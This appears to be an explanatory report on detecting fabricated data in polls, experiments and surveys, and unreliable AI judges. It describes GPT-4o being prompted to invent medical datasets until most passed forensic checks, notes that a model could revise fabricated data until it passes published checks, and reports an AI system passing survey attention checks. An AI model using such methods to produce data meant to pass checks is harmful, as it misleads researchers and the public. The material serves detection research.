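Del Ali, the firm's president, told the political news site Talking Points Memo that "we conducted EVERY poll properly". Daily Kos sued, alleging that Research 2000 had at first seemed willing to supply its raw data and then stalled, according to the trade publication Research Live (2010). Research Live reported the next day that Ali called the charges "pure lies" and said Daily Kos owed him a six-figure sum. In a longer statement, reproduced on Daily Kos, he pointed out that Gallup had also reported the same 46% approval for Obama several times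 in June. But real polls normally repeat some figures, and Research 2000's did so too rarely.

Ali also wrote that he weighted the data heavily and would "using the margin of error adjust the top line" (the national figure), then change the subgroups to fit. A blogger on Daily Kos worked out how this could produce the matching pairs. Adding a whole number of points to the national figure for women and subtracting the same number for men gives two results that differ by an even number, so both are odd or both are even. Even under this explanation, some of the published figures came from Ali's judgement.

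The parties settled before the court heard the evidence. By the following summer, Ali had paid $9,000 and was late with a larger payment, according to Research Live's *Research 2000 pays thousands to settle Daily Kos case*. A 2026 post on the CPS Blog, prompted by a newer fake poll, treats it as fact that Research 2000 interviewed nobody. Grebner and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, which the statistics support. They didn't know how the firm had produced its figures, but were confident that the figures could not accurately describe random polls.

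### Tests against known inventions

These cases became famous because a test worked, so they are weak evidence of how often such tests fail. To measure that, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) paid researchers to invent data and offered a bonus for the inventions that were hardest to detect (*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*).

In their first study, 39 psychology researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just read. In the second, 28 researchers invented individual results for the Stroop task, in which volunteers name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The genuine data came from 36 and 21 laboratories in large replication projects. The AUCs were:

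| Test | Anchoring | Stroop |
|---|---|---|
| Groups too alike where no difference was expected | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| Standard deviations too alike | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Main effect too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Unusual link between averages and standard deviations | – | 0.82–0.83 |
| First digits | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |

Digit tests failed here. Response times cover too narrow a range for Benford's law, and the invented averages fit the law better than the genuine ones nearly every time, which gave an AUC of 0.02. The most practical clue was exaggerated effects. In the anchoring data, the typical invented effect was a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.66 in the genuine data. Using a random number generator seemed to help the inventors hide the exaggeration in the anchoring study but not in the Stroop study.

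The tests of standard deviations had high AUCs but could also flag genuine data. At the usual 5% cutoff, the test would have flagged all 28 invented Stroop data sets and all 21 genuine ones. It could rank them perfectly only because there were genuine data for comparison. In the anchoring study, the version planned in advance treated all four experiments as if they had the same true spread, although they used different units, such as miles and babies. One way of calculating it flagged every data set, real or invented. The AUC of 0.83 comes from a version that the researchers corrected after seeing this. With a strict 1% cutoff, it caught 9 of the 39 invented data sets (23%) and flagged none from the 36 laboratories.

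When many centres in a clinical trial take the same measurements, central statistical monitoring can test each centre's data against the others', often while the trial is still running. In the stroke trial that de Viron and colleagues reanalysed, this method wrongly flagged four of 59 centres (about 7%). Its detection rate can't be estimated from that trial, which had only one fraud.

Investigators can also check whether the groups in a randomised trial are too alike. Chance alone assigns the treatments, so the p-values for differences between the groups before treatment should spread evenly from 0 to 1. John Carlisle found too many near 1 in trials by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. A closely related test did no better than chance on the anchoring data. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore object to Carlisle's later use of the method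 on about 5,000 trials without further validation. Crone (2025) also finds, in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, that earlier studies conflict on which tools work.

### Data invented by language models

A language model that can write and run code doesn't share people's difficulty with randomness. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent data for a trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant, with one wrongly appearing better. AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) reprints a *Nature* news story about the experiment. *Nature* asked two specialists to screen the data. They found names that didn't match the patients' recorded sex, no correlation between eye measurements before and after surgery, and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. Matthias Wjst argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset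 that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, that credible data would be much harder to produce.

Wjst then joined Taloni, Coco and colleagues for a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They had GPT-4o invent 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 checks on them. The data failed 103 (34%). All 12 sets had mismatched names, first visits at weekends and almost no correlation between measurements that should be related. Seven had repetitive last digits.

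The researchers used these failures to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the chatbot. Its 12 data sets failed only 14 of the 304 checks (4.6%), and four passed as authentic. Better instructions removed most of the traces, so machine-made data need not contain the original flaws.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in 2026. A model that can run code could apply the published checks to its own data and revise the data until it passes them, so passing would be weak evidence of honesty. The most reliable checks would then use information from outside the data set, such as whether the patients exist and came in on the recorded dates.

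## Invented interviews, respondents and polls

Survey firms can sometimes call a household back and ask whether an interview took place, so surveys are one of the few fields in which researchers have real data from known fabricators. The fabricator may be an interviewer, a respondent or the polling firm itself.

### Interviewers who make up interviews

An interviewer who fills in the questionnaire at home saves hours of travel and talk, but the answers have to look ordinary. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, list the habits that researchers expect of someone who wants to finish quickly and avoid attention:

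| Part of the interview | Expected when the interviewer invents it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | More middle answers, fewer extreme ones | Extreme answers can contradict each other |
| Differences between respondents | Smaller | The interviewer relies on stereotypes |
| Questions that lead to follow-ups | More answers that avoid the follow-ups | Saves time |
| Length | Short, even per question | Nobody needs the questions read aloud |
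| Multiple-choice questions left blank | Fewer | Blanks look suspicious |
| "Other, please specify" | Rarer | It takes effort to make something up |
| Incomes and working hours | Fewer round numbers | Real people round |
| Phone numbers and email addresses | Often missing | Prevents the firm from calling back |
| Interviewer's rating of how it went | Very positive | A smooth interview attracts no attention |

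Some signs of fabrication would normally count as signs of good data. For example, a complete questionnaire with exact figures and a cooperative respondent is slightly more suspicious than one with gaps and round numbers.

The researchers tested 32 such indicators on a 2016 survey of refugees in Germany, for which 98 interviewers submitted 4,816 personal interviews. Three falsifiers had submitted 351 of these (7.3%). Routine checks had exposed the first, who invented all 289 of her interviews. Her response rate was 86%, compared with 48% for the honest interviewers. Further investigation confirmed two more, who had started inventing whole interviews only in the second half of the survey.

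The simplest method combines 32 indicators into one score for each interviewer. For each indicator, it subtracts the average for all interviewers from the interviewer's own average and divides by the standard deviation, with the sign chosen so that positive numbers are suspicious. It then adds up the results and flags anyone whose total is far above the rest.

Weak clues can add up to a strong one this way. If the 32 indicators were unrelated, their total would have a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7. An interviewer could then cross a cutoff of two standard deviations by being only 0.35 standard deviations more suspicious than average on every indicator. In practice, crossing the cutoff takes a larger deviation because many indicators overlap. For instance, fewer extreme answers usually mean more middle ones.

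Cluster analysis treats each interviewer as a point with 32 coordinates and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Ward's method chooses the merger that adds least to the spread within groups. Single linkage merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest, so outliers join last.

| Method | Falsifiers caught, of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, cutoff at 1.75 or 2 standard deviations | 3 | 2 |
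| Sum, cutoff at 2.25 standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Ward's method, four groups | 3 | 2 |
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |

The honest interviewers these methods flagged had each done very few interviews. An average over four interviews varies about 3.5 times as much as an average over 49, the mean workload in this survey.

These hit rates are encouraging, but they depend on the analyst's choices. Raising the cutoff by a quarter of a standard deviation lets two falsifiers escape detection, including the one who invented 289 interviews. At the cutoff of two standard deviations, leaving out one indicator, such as the one for round numbers, can also let her escape. The results of Ward's method depend on the number of groups. Under one standard index, the best number was two instead of four, which would have put 27 honest interviewers in the suspicious group along with the three falsifiers. Schwanhäuser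 and colleagues preferred four partly because they expected falsifiers to be a minority.

Three successes are also limited evidence, because a method that catches only half of all falsifiers would catch all three one time in eight. The investigators found the second and third falsifiers partly by statistical methods, so anyone whose invented data looked normal may still be among the 95 counted as honest.

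The individual indicators that best separated the falsifiers were a preference for middle answers and a lack of variation within sets of similar questions. Digit tests, which failed on psychologists' invented data, gave mixed results here. First-digit results went in the expected direction in the personal interviews but in the opposite direction in the shorter household interviews.

### Interviewers who change over time

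A multilevel model separates differences between interviewers from differences between the people they interview. In its simplest form, respondent i's answer to interviewer j is

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, uⱼ is what all of interviewer j's cases have in common, and eᵢⱼ is the rest. The interviewer's share of the variation is Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e)). It should be close to zero if interviewers visit similar people and record what they hear. If each interviewer makes up the answers, it will be larger, because one person's ideas run through the whole batch.

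Landrock (2017), in *How Interviewer Effects Differ in Real and Falsified Survey Data*, found that the answers falsifiers invented were related to their own opinions on the same questions. Real interviews showed no such interviewer effect. Landrock therefore recommends asking interviewers to complete the questionnaire themselves, so that the survey firm can compare their answers with the interviews they submit.

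Averages over a whole survey can hide a change in an interviewer's behaviour. If an interviewer invents half of the interviews, an indicator that is two standard deviations off in the invented ones will be only one standard deviation off overall. In *Detecting Interviewer Fraud Using Multilevel Models*, Olbrich, Kosyakova and colleagues (2024) instead track how each interviewer's behaviour develops during the fieldwork. They distinguish steady falsifiers who make little effort, steady falsifiers who make a lot of effort, those who learn as they go, and those who start suddenly. Steady falsifiers who make a lot of effort are probably the hardest to catch, because their behaviour doesn't change and they are rarely careless.

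In a doctoral thesis, Olbrich reports that a model identified the verified falsifiers in one dataset and flagged several interviewers as suspicious in data with no verified fraud. Without call-backs, nobody can tell how many of those flagged had falsified interviews.

### How ordinary invented answers look

Checks during fieldwork can catch fabrication that later analysis would miss. *How Worried Should We Be?* (Castorena, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a face-to-face survey in Venezuela in 2016 and 2017, during shortages and unrest. The interviewers' devices recorded the timing, the location and parts of the conversation, and took a photograph, which in one case showed the interviewer in bed. The team cancelled and replaced more than 650 of 1,500 interviews and judged 460 of them fraudulent. The usual rate in surveys of this type was about 2%. The interviewers had known that they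 were being monitored and that colleagues had already lost their jobs because of it.

The team replaced the invented interviews with real ones, so it could compare the two. It paired 420 invented interviews with real ones from people of the same sex and age group in the same area. The averages differed significantly on between 12% and 49% of 113 questions about attitudes, depending on how strictly the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Where they differed, the gap was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The invented answers varied less than the real ones on 82% of the questions.

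A gap of that size on one question doesn't prove that an interviewer falsified data, so the German methods combine many indicators. But those methods flag interviewers who differ from the others, and Schwanhäuser and colleagues warn that clustering may not work when most interviewers are falsifying.

Leaving the invented interviews in would have done limited damage to the survey's conclusions. The researchers would have drawn a different conclusion about how opinion had changed since 2014 on 7 of 49 questions, and the relationships between answers mostly held up. Apparently the interviewers knew roughly what Venezuelans thought, so they could invent answers that looked like good data with little effort.

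### Respondents who match too well

Someone who copies a real interview and changes a few answers avoids most of the traces described so far. The copy keeps a real person's extreme answers and round numbers, as well as the expected relationships between answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched more than 1,000 public datasets for such near-duplicates.

They compared each respondent with everyone else in the survey and recorded the highest share of questions on which any other person gave the same answers. They treated a match above 85% as suspicious, and a survey as likely to contain falsified data if more than 5% of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five surveys from major international projects exceeded that 5% threshold. *Comment on “Don’t Get Duped”*, a published response that supported the paper, reports that a quarter of surveys outside the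 OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded it, compared with 4% of those inside.

The 85% cutoff was based partly on simulations of 1,000 people answering 100 yes-or-no questions at random, with yes and no equally likely. Two such people give the same answer to 50 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Each person can be compared with 999 others, and the closest of them will typically match on about 66 questions, which is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. In 100,000 simulated surveys, no two people matched on more than 85 questions.

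Real opinions are less evenly divided. If a share p of people say yes to a question, two of them give the same answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is the share of respondents who answer yes to a yes/no question, two people answering independently will agree 50% of the time when p is 0.5, but 82% of the time when p is 0.9. In a survey of 1,000 people with 100 questions where p is 0.9, nearly everyone would match somebody on more than 85 questions.

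The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that runs its own international surveys, made this objection in detail in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), which repeated the simulation with a different, randomly chosen p for each question. In the typical survey, 15% of respondents were now above the cutoff with 60 questions, and 91% with 20 questions. The percentage also rose with more respondents or fewer possible answers per question.

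They then applied the cutoff to four of Pew's own US telephone surveys, in which supervisors had monitored the interviews. Between 12% and 39% of respondents were above it. In a large survey on religion, the share was 39% among Mormons, 33% among atheists and 1% among Jews, though all three groups answered the same 41 questions. People who share a worldview give similar answers without copying one another.

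Robbins replied, in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), that the test only flags surveys for investigation and that 85% is "not a magic number". The Arab Barometer, a survey project that Robbins directs, had used the program to find a small set of fabricated interviews. Another project discovered that it had published the wrong file.

The figure of one in five is not a reliable estimate of fraud, because the cutoff has no fixed false-positive rate and nobody can say how many of the flagged surveys were honest. Pew's examples don't fully discredit the cutoff, since its political surveys had only about 30 to 50 questions. In the long-running American surveys that Kuriakose and Robbins used as a benchmark, all with at least 100 questions, fewer than 0.05% of respondents were above the cutoff. But asking more questions doesn't fully prevent false positives.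 When Simmons and colleagues drew samples of 100 or 120 questions from a Lebanese survey that the test had cleared, they still found more high matches than in American data. The gap between OECD countries and the rest could therefore reflect fabrication, more uniform opinions or different questions.

The measure is more convincing within a single survey. If one interviewer's cases match each other far more often than those of colleagues in the same district, shared opinions are a poor explanation. Pew made a similar comparison between the three firms that did the interviewing for its religion survey. The share of high matches was between 4% and 7% at all three.

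### A poll with no respondents

When a firm invents a whole poll, an investigator has no work by honest colleagues to compare it with. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages election polls, therefore bought a comparison in October 2026 when it investigated Wedgewood Polls, a new and prolific US firm. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes the investigation.

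After a tip, the investigators asked Wedgewood for the raw data behind its latest poll, on the Senate race in Mississippi. Wedgewood said it had collected the answers through Pollfish, a company that recruits people online and in mobile apps. The investigators then paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews about the same race to see what genuine Pollfish data looked like.

One column in the file identified each respondent by a string of digits, and about half of these strings began with a hyphen. Another column numbered each interview, apparently counting every interview Pollfish had ever conducted, so the numbers rose almost perfectly in step with submission time. Pollfish confirmed that both patterns were normal, and another pollster's data had them too. Wedgewood's identifiers did not follow these patterns.

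The sample was also suspiciously clean. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that their sample underrepresents, and the design effect measures how much this costs in precision. For n respondents with weights wᵢ, it is

n · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

Equal weights give a design effect of 1. Wedgewood's was 1.18, compared with 2.4 for voters in a large academic election study in 2024. At 1.18, a poll of 600 people is as precise as an unweighted poll of about 508, and at 2.4 it is as precise as one of 250. This is weaker evidence than the identifiers, because a pollster who fills quotas for each group can get a low design effect honestly. A forger thinks about plausible opinions and demographics, but would have to know how the vendor keeps its records to get the identifier columns right.

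On 20 October, the investigators asked Wedgewood for comment. The firm responded by publicly admitting that it had fabricated its data, which confirmed the fabrication more conclusively than anything in the Research 2000 case.

Statistical tests exposed the fabrication only after someone had reason to run them. When Wedgewood first appeared, it answered FiftyPlusOne's questions about who ran it. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, reviewed the firm's methods statement and accepted its polls. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) reports that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin also included its results in their averages. Earlier in the campaign, the same kind of vetting had stopped a cruder fake, Median Strategies. That firm released invented polls without saying who ran it and ignored requests for information, so the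 main independent averages left its polls out, according to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*.

### Real respondents with altered answers

The Public Sentiment Institute, another US pollster, did interview people. In its polls of the 2026 Republican primary for governor of Florida, Jay Collins had more than 20% support, which the firm thought was too high. It picked out Collins supporters whose other answers resembled those of a rival coalition's supporters and, in its words, "leaned those respondents toward James Fishback". FiftyPlusOne found that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June for polling, and that the firm had not disclosed this.

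The checks that exposed Wedgewood would have found nothing here, because the respondents existed, their identifiers and timings were genuine, and nearly all their answers were their own. Comparing vote choice with the other answers would not have helped much either. The firm changed the votes that fitted a respondent's profile worst, so the altered data would look more consistent than the original data.

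For people with that profile, the recorded vote no longer depended on whether they had said Collins or Fishback. This meets the definition of a fabricated label, with the profile as the easily obtained signal. The election result served as a trusted answer and exposed the problem, because Fishback did much worse than these polls had suggested. Other firms' polls had also put Fishback lower. The firm then reviewed its own errors and explained what it had done. The election result alone could not have shown whether the firm had altered votes or made an honest mistake, and the firm had also made an honest mistake by expecting too many young voters.

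### Respondents who don't read the questions

Opt-in online polls have no interviewer, and people sign up in exchange for small rewards. Some click through as fast as they can, and some lie about who they are to qualify for more surveys. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents as one reason for the difficulty.

Respondents who give false answers can make a survey show a trend that doesn't exist. In March 2026, the polling company YouGov withdrew a survey that had appeared to show a revival in churchgoing among young adults in England and Wales. People who falsely claim to be young and tend to answer yes could produce a result like that even if churchgoing had not increased.

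For the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing them from a survey of 11,114 US adults, held just after the 2024 presidential election:

- **Trap questions** asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. One yes was enough for removal.
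- **Prescreening** used Sentry, a commercial system that asks a few questions before the survey and checks the respondent's device, location and browser.
- **Voter-file matching** asked for a name and address, and kept only people who appeared in a national database of voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
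| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an off-topic, gibberish or machine-written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Ten percent of respondents said they had been to the space station, and between 6% and 9% said yes to each of the other three trap questions. If the answers had been independent, about 29% of respondents would have said yes to at least one. Only 18% did, so many of them must have said yes to more than one.

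Nobody knows which respondents were bogus, so the study can't give hit rates or false-positive rates. It compares the methods by the quality of the data that remained, which is partly circular. Yes-saying was bound to fall because trap questions remove people who say yes too often, and prescreening includes an open-ended question, so the remaining written answers were bound to improve.

The order of the possible answers is a fairer test because none of the methods used it to select people. Before screening, 43% of respondents opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally when the opposing answer came first, and 34% when it came second. Pew Research Center found that trap questions cut this gap from 9 points to 4, while voter-file matching increased it to 14. Averaged over 13 questions, trap questions reduced the effect of order from 7 points to 3, and prescreening did almost as well.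 Since prescreening removed far more people for a similar gain, many of those it removed were probably honest. The company that owns Sentry also supplied the sample.

Voter-file matching failed because careful people don't like giving out their address. Among the half of respondents who refused to give theirs, only 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The share was still 12% among people whose details matched a voter record, so the matching itself did little to remove bogus respondents. Some of them had evidently given real names and addresses, perhaps someone else's.

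Trap questions were 22 points more likely to flag people who described themselves as Hispanic than those who described themselves as white. Mercer argues that insincere respondents often claim to be Hispanic or young, and that many of these claims are probably false. If the flagged respondents were telling the truth about themselves, the test would be discarding a minority's answers, as filters based on agreement can.

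The voting figures show why data should not be judged by one known result. Trump won by about two points, so the unscreened survey, which had the candidates tied, came closest, but only because two errors offset each other. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the honest respondents, while people who said yes to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points, perhaps because bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner. Removing this second group left only the error in Harris's favour.

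### Respondents that are AI models

In that survey, from November 2024, about 1% of the written answers looked machine-made, but the coders could only count those with an obvious style. A year later, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI system built to take surveys passed nearly all standard attention checks. Questions that catch careless people, such as whether they have been to the space station, are unlikely to catch a capable language model, which can easily work out that an ordinary person hasn't.

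Pew recruits its main panel offline by random sampling, which keeps out people who sign up many times to collect rewards. This method doesn't stop a genuine panel member from having a chatbot answer the questionnaire.

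## Detecting unreliable judges when the judges are AI models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. The grading model, called a judge, receives a question, one or more answers and often some evidence, such as an image, text passages or a reference answer. It returns a verdict such as "correct" or "the first answer is better". Developers use these verdicts to filter training data, choose between outputs and give rewards to models during training, so a judge's errors can spread to the models it grades.

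An AI judge nearly always processes what it receives, so "did not look" here means that its verdict would have been the same with the evidence removed, or replaced by evidence that calls for a different verdict. Such a verdict is fabricated, though it may still be right, because the judge relied on other signals, such as the answer's wording or facts memorised in training. This is easier to test in AI judges than in people, because an AI judge can grade the same answer again with altered evidence and no memory of the first time.

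### Removing the evidence

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, first with the image and then without it. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On a second benchmark, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. The image never added more than about four points for any of the six judges compared.

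The judges mostly preferred whichever answer gave more detail. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when people had preferred the less informative answer. Yet the judges often answered correctly when asked the question directly, so they could read the image but didn't use it for the verdict.

A judge's accuracy can stay level while many of its verdicts change, because some become right and others become wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, therefore counted changed verdicts. Four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was a picture of something else. Four open-weight judges changed 24% when the image was blank and 41% when it was a picture of something else. A test with a blank image can show that a judge notices a missing picture, but not that it checks what a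 picture contains.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges 300 claims with passages that fact-checkers had collected for other claims, so the right verdict was "not enough information". A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a different verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. These verdicts matched the fact-checkers' own in 27 of the 43 cases and 17 of the 21, and most repeated what the same judge had decided with the proper evidence. Many probably came from memory.

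Other errors came from misreading. In a more elaborate procedure, where two models propose quotations and a third audits them, the models labeled the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals as refuted, citing a passage about a prank website called React 365.

Even harmless changes alter some verdicts. When Pavlíček and colleagues changed only the order of the passages, the 9-billion-parameter judge's verdict switched between right and wrong on 8% of the claims. Anyone counting changed verdicts has to subtract this background rate.

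### Replacing the evidence

Some judges receive a reference answer and only have to decide whether another answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this matching task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. The model often rejected answers that agreed with the wrong reference. When the wrong reference agreed with a judge's own mistaken belief, the drop nearly disappeared, which suggests that the judges were grading from memory.

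GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Newer judges may therefore be much less likely to ignore a false reference. A judge that does ignore one can't be trusted to check answers about anything it hasn't already learned, even though ignoring a false reference might seem sensible.

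The reverse test keeps the evidence and changes the text around the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a plausible explanation to answers about images. On average, the share of wrong answers that 14 judges rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a spammer (a judge whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is right), fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The explanations made the judges more lenient, but the judges were already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

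A judge can use the evidence and still give the same verdict when the evidence changes. Khanbayov and Kurban took explanations containing one false claim about an image, then edited the image to make the claim true. Their score is the share of verdicts that changed after the edit, minus the share that changed when they only re-encoded the image. A judge that ignores the image should score zero. Llama-3.2-Vision scored zero on 22 science questions, but when the researchers showed it the original images, it rated the accurate explanation above the false one every time. Its ratings changed in response to the edits, but not enough to cross the line between "pass" and "fail".

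Khanbayov and Kurban call this a false alarm. They found six among 36 combinations of judge and dataset when they treated any score below 0.20 as a failure. They recommend always running the second check, on unedited images, alongside the first.

### How nine judges become two

Developers often use a panel of judges, hoping that the majority will outvote one judge's mistakes. This works best if the judges' errors are conditionally independent, which is unlikely for models trained on much the same text by similar methods.

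Agreement among judges also does not show that they used the evidence. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured agreement among three AI judges of Thai bar-exam essays on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.77 with all the materials, 0.57 without the grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners who had all the materials reached 0.36. The AI judges therefore agreed with each other more than the examiners did even when materials were missing, though they may have been drawing on real legal knowledge.

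The Kish formula, borrowed from survey sampling, converts shared errors into an effective number of votes. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 answers wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

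k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.5, the average error rate of a panel of three judges is as uncertain as that of 1.5 independent judges. For a panel of nine, the equivalent is 1.8 independent judges, and it never exceeds 2, however many judges are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items each from MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and from AlphaNLI, where the task is to pick the better of two hypotheses. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

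| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, out of 9 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9%). Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

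The Dawid-Skene algorithm scored 1.3 points below a simple majority vote on MNLI, probably because it gave too much weight to judges that err together. Weights based on the judges' true accuracies did little better than the majority vote, at 72.2%. Choosing the best single judge would often have worked better, but identifying that judge also requires trusted answers.

Using one judge from each family didn't help. Kohli kept the best judge from each of the seven families, and the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Losing two judges explains part of the drop, since seven judges with the original correlation would have an effective number of 2.09. The rest came from a rise in the average correlation to about 0.44. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, and models from different companies were nearly as correlated as models from the same one. The most correlated pair was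 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Pavlíček and colleagues found something similar among fact-checking judges. A Gemma model and a Qwen model of about the same size were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The errors of two Qwen models of different sizes were less similar.

People disagree about many of the items in Kohli's study, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

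### Better judges, more similar mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right reply 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

A panel with a larger effective number of judges isn't always more accurate. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open-weight ones had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three frontier models alone. The small models' mistakes differed from the frontier models' partly because the small models made many more.

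Shared errors also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are when each vote is counted as a separate observation. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of replies would then provide 1,000 observations. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect on repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category, with a panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote, but in only 52% when they counted each pair as one observation. In the mathematics category, the two methods almost never disagreed.

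If a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average correlation may also fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to see which judges fail together. Calculating the effective number also requires trusted answers, because we must know which verdicts are errors before we can correlate them.

### Repairs without trusted answers

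Several methods published in 2026 try to get more out of a panel using only its votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of conditional independence. An Ising model, originally a physicist's model of magnets, describes things that tend to line up with their neighbours. Write Jⱼ = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Given the true answer Y,

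Pr(J₁, …, J_K | Y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W is zero, this is the Dawid-Skene model. If the W's are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the W's change with the true answer, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

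Suppose, as an extreme case, that nine judges toss separate coins when a comment is harmless but all follow one shared coin when it is toxic. Each judge votes "toxic" half the time either way, so Dawid-Skene labels all nine as spammers and gets no information from their votes. But the judges always agree on toxic comments and agree on only about one in 256 harmless ones, so a unanimous vote, even for "harmless", is strong evidence that the comment is toxic.

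Real judges are nothing like this, but the method still outperformed the classical ones on three real tasks (judging relevance, toxicity and summaries). However, it has more quantities to estimate. For nine judges, the full model has 91, compared with 19 for Dawid-Skene. It also can't distinguish an item that every judge gets wrong from one that every judge gets right if the votes are the same, because it uses only the votes.

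*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of conditional independence and simplifies the rest. It assumes that each model has a single reliability and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the other candidate answers. EM estimates the reliabilities from unlabelled questions. Combining nine small models with this method gave correct answers to 76.9% of 1,560 exam questions, two percentage points more than the best single model and about the same as when the weights were fitted to known answers. The models were answering questions rather than grading other models, but the statistical problem is the same.

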